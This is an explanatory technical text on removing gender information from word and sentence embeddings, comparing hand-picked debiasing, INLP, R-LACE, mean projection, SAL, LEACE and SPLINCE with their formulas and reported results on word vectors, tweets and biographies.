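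Some researchers have stopped using adversarial training for practical reasons. *BLIND* (2022) reports that it was "highly unstable and impractical" in its experiments. The paper instead compares against projection methods, including RLACE, which is still adversarial but restricts both sides to linear operations.

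## How do projections remove what linear probes find?

A projection leaves the model as it is and edits its vectors afterwards. As in the correction of the instrument recordings described earlier, it deletes a direction, here the one that a linear probe for gender relies on. With $w$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, each vector $x$ becomes

$$Px = x - (w \cdot x)\,w = (I - ww^\top)\,x$$

After the projection, $w \cdot Px = 0$ for every input, so the probe gives them all the same answer. Projection is much simpler than adversarial training, and it works on vectors that someone else's model has already produced. Choosing which directions to remove is the hard part, because a different probe may find gender along a direction that the projection left in place.

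### A gender direction chosen by hand

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, chose the direction from pairs of words. They studied word2vec, a word embedding trained on Google News, in which subtracting word vectors solves analogies. For example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

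*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings* takes ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have several meanings ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb). The paper then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounts for most of the variation, and the paper uses it as the gender direction $g$.

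Their "hard debiasing" then has two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts the part along $g$ from the vector of every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", and rescales the vector to length 1. The second, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the parts of the two vectors outside $g$ with their average and makes their parts along $g$ equal and opposite. After both steps, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". A drawback of equalising is that "grandfather" loses the separate sense it has in "to grandfather a regulation".

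Someone also has to decide which words should keep their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

In a test of the result, ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 strongest "she"–"he" analogies. The share of analogies that at least half of the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points.

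### What the hand-picked direction missed

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an indirect bias between words that are both supposed to be gender-neutral. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. They reported that debiasing improved such cases, but their only evidence was examples.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured what was left. Their main observation was that most words keep their old neighbours. The algebra explains why. Deleting $g$ changes the similarity of two words $u$ and $v$ from $u \cdot v$ to

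$$u \cdot v - (u \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$$

before rescaling. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the average occupation had a component of 0.08 along $g$, ignoring the sign. For two such occupations the similarity changes by $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$, which is hardly enough to rearrange a neighbourhood.

Gonen and Goldberg took the words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, left out words that are gendered by definition, and ran several tests:

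| Test | Original vectors | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between gender bias and two automatic clusters (1,000 words) | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear classifier on 4,000 new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

The results were similar for GN-GloVe, an embedding whose developers had tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training. The nonlinear classifier was still right 96.53% of the time on its vectors.

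The first two rows probably overstate how much stereotype remains, because many of the words, such as "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", would cluster by meaning in any good embedding. The third row is better evidence because it concerns professions. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Association tests that used first names to represent the two genders also remained significant for career versus family, mathematics versus art, and, barely, science versus art ($p = 0.047$).

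Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They worry less about analogies than about a CV classifier that learns to favour male candidates from a few gendered words and then generalises to other such words, which it could do without using the direction from "he" to "she".

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the projection but used trained probes to find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the following steps:

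1. Train a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the vectors. Its weights form a matrix $W$, with a single row if the attribute has two values.
2. Compute the nullspace of $W$, which is the set of all vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$.
3. Project every vector onto this nullspace. The probe from step 1 is now useless.
4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and go back to step 2, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

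Researchers call the final state linear guardedness. The output is one matrix $P$, the product of all the projections, which can be applied to new inputs.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because a linear probe's weights are built from its training vectors, which no longer have any component along the deleted directions. The projections therefore do not interfere with one another and can be applied in any order. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from each round. The distance between two vectors changes by no more than the difference between their components along $w$, so two words with equal components stay exactly as far apart as before.

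An invented example shows why one round is usually not enough. Suppose each biography's vector has two numbers, and women's average is 2 higher than men's on both. Within each group, the numbers vary independently in bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The best linear probe gives more weight to the less noisy number. Each weight is the difference in averages divided by the variance, which gives 2/1 and 2/4, a ratio of 4 to 1. This probe is right 87% of the time.

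Deleting the direction (4, 1) leaves the direction at right angles to it, (1, −4). Along this direction the two groups' averages still differ by 1.46, with a standard deviation of 1.96, so a new probe is right about 65% of the time. INLP has to delete this direction as well, and then nothing is left of the vector.

The probes in many of these experiments were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two groups by the widest possible gap. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a further weakness of SVMs. Only the points near the boundary determine an SVM's direction. Removing that direction guarantees that no flat surface separates the groups perfectly, but one may still separate most of the points, which lie further from the boundary.

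Each round of projection removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. A probe for three classes has three rows of weights, so each round can remove up to three dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors with three classes (male-biased, female-biased and neutral), so they may have removed as many as 105 dimensions. For BERT's biography vectors, they trained 300 probes for two genders, which would remove 300 of the 768 dimensions.

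### What INLP did to word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the words in the GloVe experiment by their position along the direction between "he" and "she". They took the 7,500 words furthest towards each end, plus 7,500 neutral ones. Gonen and Goldberg had criticised this direction, but the experiment used it only to label the words, and the probes could use any other direction that predicted those labels.

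Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, as expected, because INLP only guards against linear classifiers. Another nonlinear classifier, the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. If the researchers had tried only that one, they might have concluded that INLP had removed all the gender information.

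They also tested whether learning the directions works better than choosing them by hand. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, and 80.7% after they deleted the differences between ten word pairs chosen by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They conclude that embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of. That is probably right, but the comparison may favour INLP. If its ten rounds used the same three-class probes as the main experiment, INLP could have deleted up to 30 directions, compared with ten for the word pairs.

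The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found disappeared. A measure of the overlap between two automatically generated clusters and the two groups of words fell from 100% to 0.31%, and the three association tests with first names were no longer significant. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of originally biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

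Ravfogel and colleagues caution that some of this correlation may be harmless. If science words were originally male-biased, "chemist" will still count as male-biased because it is close to other science words, and no one would want to move it away from them. The measure cannot distinguish such cases from real stereotypes.

After the projection, the nearest neighbours of ordinary words mostly stayed sensible. Those of first names changed more, often from other first names to surnames and places. The closest neighbour of "Robert" went from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" from "Anna" to "Hagia". The vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity also rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This surprised Ravfogel and colleagues, since a projection can only lose information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues later got the same improvement by deleting one targeted direction and then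 random ones, so removing gender was evidently not the cause.

### Tweets and biographies

To use INLP with a neural classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues first trained the whole network on its main task. They then ran INLP on the vectors that enter the last layer and retrained only that layer. They trained each probe on examples from one randomly chosen class to hide gender within each class as well, as the conditional adversaries described earlier do.

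They first tried this on the DIAL tweets, skewing the share of African-American English as described earlier.

| Share among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before and after | TPR gap before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 75% | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 0.45, 0.15 |

INLP reduced the gap most where it was largest, but accuracy there fell by 17 points. Some of that drop comes from losing a shortcut, because a classifier using only dialect would be right 80% of the time in the 80% case. The lost shortcut can't explain all of the drop, since the classifier trained on balanced data reached 76% without it. Either INLP also removed information about sentiment, or the network trained on skewed data had learned less about sentiment. The number of rounds controls the trade-off between reducing the gap and keeping accuracy.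 In the 80% case, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped faster after that.

The researchers left pronouns and names in the *Bias in Bios* biographies and compared three kinds of vector. For one, they summed the FastText word embeddings over each biography.

| | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained | 100 | 150 | 300 |
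| Profession accuracy before and after | 78.2%, 80.1% | 78.1%, 73.0% | 80.9%, 75.2% |
| TPR gap (root mean square) before and after | 0.203, 0.124 | 0.184, 0.089 | 0.184, 0.095 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women, before and after | 0.894, 0.670 | 0.896, 0.425 | 0.883, 0.470 |

The gap roughly halved for FastText and BERT. Gaps can also shrink when a classifier gets worse for everyone, so the last two columns alone would leave some doubt, but with word counts, accuracy rose while the gap shrank. De-Arteaga and colleagues lowered the correlation only to 0.71 by scrubbing names and pronouns from the text, so for FastText the projection did considerably better than scrubbing.

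When text is represented as word counts, we can see which words the projection affected. The weights of "Ms.", "Mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, as one would hope. But some other words whose weights changed a lot seem unrelated to gender, and Ravfogel and colleagues suspect this is due to accidental correlations in the data.

A drop of 5 or 6 points in accuracy is serious for a classifier, and later researchers have tried to avoid it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several findings that linear removal also takes away information the main task needs. It adds that earlier attempts to keep more of this information lost linear guardedness.

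### R-LACE: a game against every linear probe

INLP finds the best probe, deletes its direction and only then checks how well the next probe does. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, also written RLACE), which instead searches for the projection that most reduces how well any linear probe can do.

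The user fixes the number $k$ of directions to delete from vectors of $D$ numbers. The allowed projections are

$$\mathcal{P}_k = \{\, I - U^\top U \;:\; U \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times D},\; UU^\top = I_k \,\}$$

where the rows of $U$ are the deleted directions. With $x_n$ as the vector and $z_n$ as the protected attribute of example $n$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(z_n,\; \sigma(\theta^\top P x_n)\big)$$

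The function $\sigma$ turns the probe's score into a probability, and the loss $\ell$ grows as predictions get worse. The probe's weights $\theta$ are chosen to make the loss small, and the projection $P$ is chosen to make it large. Adversarial training has the same opposing objectives, but here the encoder is no longer trained, and $P$ can only delete $k$ directions.

Gradient methods cannot move freely within $\mathcal{P}_k$, because a mixture of two projections is generally not a projection. In two dimensions, for example, the average of "keep only the first number" and "keep only the second" is "halve both", which deletes nothing. R-LACE therefore relaxes the problem and allows all such mixtures. The enlarged set is called the Fantope:

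$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{\, A = A^\top \;:\; 0 \preceq A \preceq I,\; \text{tr}(A) = D-k \,\}$$

In words, $A$ is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $D-k$. A true projection is the special case in which $D-k$ eigenvalues are 1 and $k$ are 0. (The paper prints the sum as $k$, which fits the deleted part $I-P$ rather than $P$ itself.)

Training alternates between the two sides:

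1. Hold $P$ fixed and move $\theta$ one gradient step towards a lower loss.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and move $P$ one gradient step towards a higher loss.
3. This step may take $P$ outside the Fantope. To bring it back, subtract the same number from all its eigenvalues and cut off the results at 0 and 1, choosing the number so that they add up to the right total. With $D = 3$ and $k = 1$, eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4 become 1, 0.75 and 0.25.
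4. At the end, round the $k$ smallest eigenvalues to 0 and the others to 1, which gives a true projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex for the probe and concave for the projection, which would make it relatively easy to solve. The game is convex for the probe, but it does not seem to be concave for the projection. The logistic loss is convex in the score $\theta^\top P x$, which is linear in $P$, so the loss is also convex in $P$. Maximising it over $P$ can therefore end in a poor local optimum.

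The case for R-LACE therefore rests on its performance. In the R-LACE experiments, the loss did not settle smoothly. For the word vectors, the researchers froze the projection after every 1,000 batches, trained a probe to convergence on the projected vectors, and kept the projection that gave the probe the highest loss. This avoids the mistake of judging an adversarial method by the adversary it was trained with.

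### What one direction achieved

When the GloVe data included only male-biased and female-biased words, deleting a single direction with R-LACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not lowered accuracy to chance after deleting 20 directions. The PCA method of Bolukbasi and colleagues did not significantly change accuracy with any number of directions from one to ten.

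Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy. The association tests improved, but not as clearly as the paper suggests. With one direction deleted, the effect sizes were:

| Test | Original | PCA | INLP | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

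The p-values for R-LACE are between 0.06 and 0.08, just short of significance. But the effect sizes are large, at about 0.8, so much of the association remained.

The biographies clearly show the difference in how much is lost. The researchers first compressed BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020. "Fine-tuned" means they had also trained BERT itself to predict professions. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

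| BERT vectors | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| Frozen, R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Frozen, R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| Frozen, INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| Frozen, INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE | 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
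| Fine-tuned, INLP | 100 | 53.0% | 85.0% | 0.113 |

On the frozen vectors, R-LACE achieved more than three quarters of INLP's reduction in the gap but lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, compared with INLP's 7.2. Most of the improvement in fairness evidently did not depend on damaging the vectors. On the fine-tuned vectors, both methods hid gender from linear probes almost completely, but the gap only changed from 0.123 to 0.117, which is less than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.011).

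For comparison, the researchers also trained BERT with a gradient reversal layer. The adversary's accuracy fell below 55%, but new probes recovered gender more than 99% of the time, and the gap was no smaller than without an adversary.

They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small greyscale portraits, where its effect is visible. Removing one direction was enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses, a smile or a beard. To hide glasses, the projection put a dark smear like sunglasses on every face. A projection can therefore hide an attribute by making all the faces look alike in that respect, without necessarily making them look as if they lack it.

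### Why INLP can delete more than it needs

In the invented example with two numbers, INLP deleted the whole vector, although deleting one direction would have been enough. The groups' averages differ by (2, 2), so the direction to delete is (1, 1). Deleting it leaves only the difference between the two numbers, which has the same average for women and men. No linear probe can then do better than chance, and half of the vector remains for other uses.

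INLP missed this direction because the best direction for *predicting* gender is not the best one to *delete*. Ravfogel and colleagues prove it for linear regression, where the probe predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. Let the matrix $X$ hold one centred vector per row and let $z$ hold the attribute. The two directions are

$$w_{\text{INLP}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top z, \qquad w_{\text{best}} = X^\top z$$

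The second direction is the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. If we project it out, the vectors no longer covary with $z$, so the error of a linear regression equals the full variance of $z$. For two groups of equal size coded as 1 and −1, this direction is the difference between the groups' averages. The factor $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ in INLP's direction corrects for the variances of the vectors' coordinates and the correlations between them. This improves the probe's predictions but turns its direction away from the difference in averages, so part of that difference remains after the projection and INLP needs another round.

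The proof covers regression only. For classification, the evidence is that R-LACE found a single sufficient direction in every experiment on gender.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from INLP's many rounds that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace. The results with R-LACE contradict this, at least for the information a linear classifier can use. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that the number of rounds is not a property of the information, because a reversible change of coordinates can alter it while the smallest number of directions that would suffice stays the same.

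If we record the second number in the invented example in units twice as large, its standard deviation and the difference between its group averages both become 1. The probe's weights are now in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the differences in averages, and INLP finishes after one round, even though no information has been added or lost. The number of rounds therefore depends on INLP and the scale of the vectors, and a result such as "gender took 35 rounds to remove" is little evidence of how complex the model's encoding of gender is.

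It also means that a two-valued attribute can be removed without a game. Mean projection, introduced by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, directly deletes the difference between the two averages. LEACE, a later method, does the same while changing the vectors as little as possible.

### Is gender a linear subspace?

These methods all assume that the information they need to remove lies in a few directions. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) named this assumption and tested it. Vargas and Cotterell point out that there is no reason in advance to expect something as complicated as gender bias to lie in a linear subspace.

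They tested this by building a nonlinear version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and checking whether it removed more bias. The new version uses kernels, functions that compare vectors as if they had been mapped into a much larger space, where some curved structures become flat. It then performs the PCA and the deletion in that space. With a linear kernel, it is identical to the original method.

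The nonlinear versions did no better than the linear method. On word2vec, the effect size for the association of gender with career and family was 1.62 originally, 1.33 after the linear method, and 1.31 to 1.32 after three nonlinear ones. On GloVe, the linear method reduced the effect size from 1.75 to 1.16, two of the nonlinear ones did about the same, and the third was worse at 1.44. Results were similar for a classifier trained to predict a word's gender bias. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, though they add that a different nonlinear technique might succeed.

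This gives the hypothesis modest support. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that Gonen and Goldberg's criticism had cast doubt on the linear method it started from. Even with that method, the career association remained large and significant. If both versions leave most of the bias behind, their similar scores are weak evidence about its shape.

The later experiments count against the strong form of the hypothesis, that a small subspace contains *all* the information about gender. If one did, deleting it would also stop nonlinear classifiers from predicting gender. But they were still right more than 90% of the time after R-LACE had deleted one direction from GloVe, and 85% of the time after 35 rounds of INLP. A larger subspace might contain all the information, but the hypothesis is trivial unless the subspace is small, because the whole space is also a linear subspace.

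Good evidence supports the weaker claim that a single direction can hold everything a *linear* classifier needs to predict a two-valued attribute. Removing that direction is enough if the vectors only go into a linear layer, and INLP and R-LACE were both published with a warning to use them that way. Researchers have developed separate methods for other uses. *MANCE* (2026) classes INLP and LEACE as linear and cites IGBP and Obliviator as methods that also target nonlinear information.

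## What is the smallest change that defeats every linear probe?

INLP and R-LACE train probes to find the directions to delete. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no training is necessary. A representation is guarded against every linear probe exactly when all groups have the same average vector, and a short formula gives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal.

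### The equal-means theorem

Let $x$ be the representation and $Z$ the protected attribute, with $Z_j$ equal to 1 for members of group $j$ and 0 for everyone else. According to the theorem, these statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts $Z$ from $x$ with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every group has the same average vector, so $\mathbb{E}[x \mid Z=j] = \mathbb{E}[x]$ for every $j$.
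- Every number in $x$ has zero covariance with every $Z_j$.

The first statement is the precise form of linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses, which is true of the usual losses for training probes. The other two statements are equivalent because

$$\text{Cov}(x_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big)$$

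which is zero only if the group's average equals the overall average.

To see why equal averages defeat a probe, take any linear probe with output $Wx+b$ and any convex loss $L$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Applied within each group, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Wx+b,\,Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid Z]+b,\;Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[x]+b,\;Z)\big]$$

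The last step uses the equal averages. The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that always outputs $W\,\mathbb{E}[x]+b$. So for every linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

The converse is easiest to see with two groups, labelled $Z = 0$ and $Z = 1$, and a probe trained on the representation $x$ with cross-entropy loss. The best constant guess is $p$, the share of examples in group 1. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is $\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)\,x] = -\text{Cov}(x,Z)$. If the covariance is not zero, some small change in the weights lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

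The theorem is about losses, and a linear rule can still beat chance on other measures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking people when the group averages are equal. In an invented example, a representation is a single number. All men have 0, nine in ten women have 1, and the remaining women have −9. Both groups average 0, yet the rule "above 0.5 means woman" is right 95% of the time if the groups are equally large. A probe trained to minimise a standard loss would not find this rule, because the few women at −9 would add too much to the loss.

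### Deleting the difference between the averages

Mean projection makes the group averages equal by deleting the direction in which they differ. An invented example compares it with INLP. Two equally large groups form bell-shaped clouds in two dimensions, with averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

The second number has the same distribution in both groups, so on its own it doesn't help predict the group. But it predicts part of the variation in the first number that is unrelated to the group, and a probe can subtract that part. The best linear probe computes $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ and is correct about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a probe that uses only $x_1$.

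One step of INLP deletes the probe's direction, (1, −0.8). The vectors still vary along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1), where the groups' averages differ by 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.33, so a new probe is right about 68% of the time. A second step would delete everything left.

Mean projection removes the component along (2, 0), which turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0, x_2)$. A linear probe then scores 50%. In this example no nonlinear classifier can do better, because the two clouds have the same shape. The expected squared distance between the old and new vectors is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = 2$.

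Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the INLP experiments with this method. On GloVe word vectors with two classes, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for the full INLP procedure. A small neural network could still predict gender correctly 81.6% of the time.

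For the biographies, they deleted one direction per profession, 28 in all. With BERT's vectors, the profession classifier had 75.2% accuracy and a TPR gap of 0.083, compared with 74.7% and 0.065 for INLP. They also report a gap of 0.001 for word counts, which is hard to believe, since chance differences in the smallest professions alone should produce a larger gap.

Averages are sensitive to outliers, as in the example with the women at −9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore propose a second method that uses the Tukey median, a point with many data points on every side of it. They prove that this method always causes nearly as many misclassifications as a single projection can guarantee, but computing the median in hundreds of dimensions requires too much computation.

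### Attributes with more than two values

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also works for attributes with several values. SAL computes the matrix $\Sigma_{xz}$ of covariances between the representation and the attribute's values. It then uses a singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the representation by how strongly they covary with the attribute, and deletes the top $k$. Belrose and colleagues show that deleting every direction that covaries with the attribute guarantees linear guardedness, and that SAL is the same as mean projection when the attribute has two values.

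The GloVe results seem to contradict this. Deleting one direction did not affect a linear classifier's accuracy, and deleting two lowered it to 50.2%. This is probably because the researchers had not centred the vectors by subtracting their overall average. With centred data and two groups, the covariance matrix has only one direction to delete. Without centring, the strongest direction can be the overall average, and the difference between the groups comes second.

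Shao and colleagues compared SAL with INLP on the DIAL tweets and the biographies. Each cell gives the accuracy on the main task and the TPR gap:

| Data | Original | INLP | SAL, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, balanced | 76%, 0.14 | 76%, 0.12 | 76%, 0.11 |
| Tweets, 80% skew | 72%, 0.40 | 52%, 0.01 | 72%, 0.18 |
| Biographies, FastText | 75%, 0.20 | 71%, 0.09 | 76%, 0.12 |
| Biographies, BERT | 80%, 0.21 | 69%, 0.06 | 78%, 0.09 |

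INLP's gap of 0.01 means little because the sentiment classifier was right only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. SAL halved the gap without losing accuracy. It took less than half a second in each experiment, while INLP took between 50 seconds and 100 minutes.

SAL also needed few race labels. When only 5,000 of 100,000 training tweets had one, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original at every skew, and the gap at 80% skew was 0.17. INLP's accuracy fell to between 57% and 59%.

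### LEACE

In the two-dimensional example, mean projection throws away all of $x_1$, although $x_2$ still predicts part of it. Since $x_2$ has no covariance with the group, we can put that prediction back without helping a linear probe. The best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. The edited vector is then $(0.8x_2,\; x_2)$, and the expected squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - 0.8x_2)^2\big] = 2 - 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.36$$

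LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does the same in any number of dimensions. An edit of the form $Px+b$ changes the covariance with the attribute from $\Sigma_{xz}$ to $P\Sigma_{xz}$, so it guards the attribute exactly when $P\Sigma_{xz} = 0$. This condition determines which directions $P$ must delete but leaves open where the points land. LEACE uses that freedom to make the expected squared change as small as possible. Its three steps move the point (2, 1) as follows:

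1. Whiten the data, so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The whitening matrix is $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of both groups together. In the example, $\Sigma$ has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The point moves to (1.31, 0.58).
2. Delete the directions that covary with the attribute, which are the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$. With two groups there is only one, here (0.94, −0.35). The point moves to (0.35, 0.94).
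3. Undo the whitening. The point ends at (0.8, 1).

We can show that no smaller edit works by rotating the whitened coordinates so that one of them carries all the covariance with the attribute. Each number in the original vector is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and a permitted edit must set the weight of the coordinate that covaries with the attribute to zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, changing any other weight can only add to the squared error, so the best edit leaves the other weights alone. This argument applies to each number in the vector separately, so the same edit is still the best even if errors in some numbers count more than errors in others.

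Written as one formula, with the overall average subtracted first, LEACE is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}\,W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

Here $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ is the projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For two groups whose averages differ by $c$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[x])}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\;c$$

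LEACE combines the two directions from the comparison of INLP and R-LACE. It subtracts along the difference in averages, $c$, and the direction of the best least-squares probe, $\Sigma^{-1}c$, determines how much it subtracts. In the example, the probe's score is $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, and LEACE subtracts this score from $x_1$.

| Edit | New vector | Best linear probe | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
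| None | $(x_1, x_2)$ | 95% | 0 |
| INLP, one step | projected onto (0.8, 1) | 68% | 0.83 |
| INLP, two steps | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | $(0, x_2)$ | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | $(0.8x_2, x_2)$ | 50% | 1.36 |

When the data are already centred and white, LEACE and mean projection are the same operation. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that one form of steering (editing a model's activations while it runs) is also equivalent to them in this case.

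LEACE is the smallest edit only among maps of the form $Px+b$. The research group EleutherAI has also derived the smallest edit among all functions of the representation. In the example, its change would be about 1.17, but computing it requires knowing the exact probability of each group for every vector.

The change can be even smaller if the attribute of every input is known. Shifting each group so that its average matches the overall average then defeats every linear probe, with a change of only 1 in the example. EleutherAI warns that this version can make the attribute easier for nonlinear classifiers to extract, and advises against training deep networks on its output.

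### Results on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on *Bias in Bios* with the last-layer vectors of a frozen BERT. Of the methods they compared, only LEACE lowered a gender probe's accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but was about 100 times slower.

| | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
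| After LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before refitting, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. The text is unclear about how the first classifier after LEACE was trained, but the contrast with the refitted one suggests that it was trained on the original vectors and applied unchanged to the edited ones.

Refitting the classifier undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. This is probably because LEACE equalises the averages over all biographies but not within each profession, such as among surgeons or among nurses, and new weights can exploit the differences that remain. A task-conditional version of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises the averages within each class instead. The lower gap of 0.084 is therefore a good guide only for systems that keep their old classifier. For a new classifier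 trained on the edited vectors, 0.158 is a better estimate.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the averages. He and colleagues show that on new data, for a strongly encoded attribute, the squared distance left between the groups' averages is proportional to $d/n$ in whitened coordinates, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of examples used to fit the edit. A rough calculation for two equal groups gives a squared distance of $4d/n$. With BERT's 768-number vectors and 5,000 labelled texts, the averages would still be about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so an ideal new probe would be right about 65% of the time. With 100,000 texts, it would be right about 53% of the time.

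### Keeping what the main task needs

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but that change may remove exactly what the main task uses. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters therefore add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE, must delete all covariance with the protected attribute and keep the covariance with the main-task label $y$ exactly as it was:

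$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The smallest edit that satisfies both conditions is, for centred data,

$$P = W^{+}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top\,W$$

The columns of $U$ span all whitened directions orthogonal to those that covary with the attribute. The columns of $V$ span the whitened directions that covary with the main task and those orthogonal to both the attribute and main-task directions. SPLINCE has no solution if the attribute and the main task covary with the representation along the same direction, because the conditions then contradict each other.

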